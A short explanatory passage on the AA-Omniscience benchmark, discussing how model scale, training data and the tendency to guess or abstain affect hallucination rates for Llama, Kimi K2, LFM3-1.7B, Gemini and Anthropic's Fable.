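For questions answered from memory, AA-Omniscience narrows the possible explanations because it excludes browsing and separates what a model knows from how it behaves when it doesn't know the answer. Scale probably explains part of the growth in knowledge, since the larger open-weight models (those anyone can download) tended to be more accurate in November 2025. Newer training data cannot have affected those scores much, because fewer than 2% of the questions concerned information first available in 2025.

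A low hallucination rate does not require a large model. Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score in 2025 than larger versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2 because it guessed less often. As of December 2026, LFM3-1.7B, which has under two billion parameters, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, after the two Gemini models. Its 8% rate is far below Fable's, although a model of that size can store only a small fraction of Fable's knowledge. Anthropic's leading model thus makes fewer errors than its 2025 predecessor mainly because it can answer more questions. Google's hallucination rate, however, must have fallen largely because its models abstain more often.
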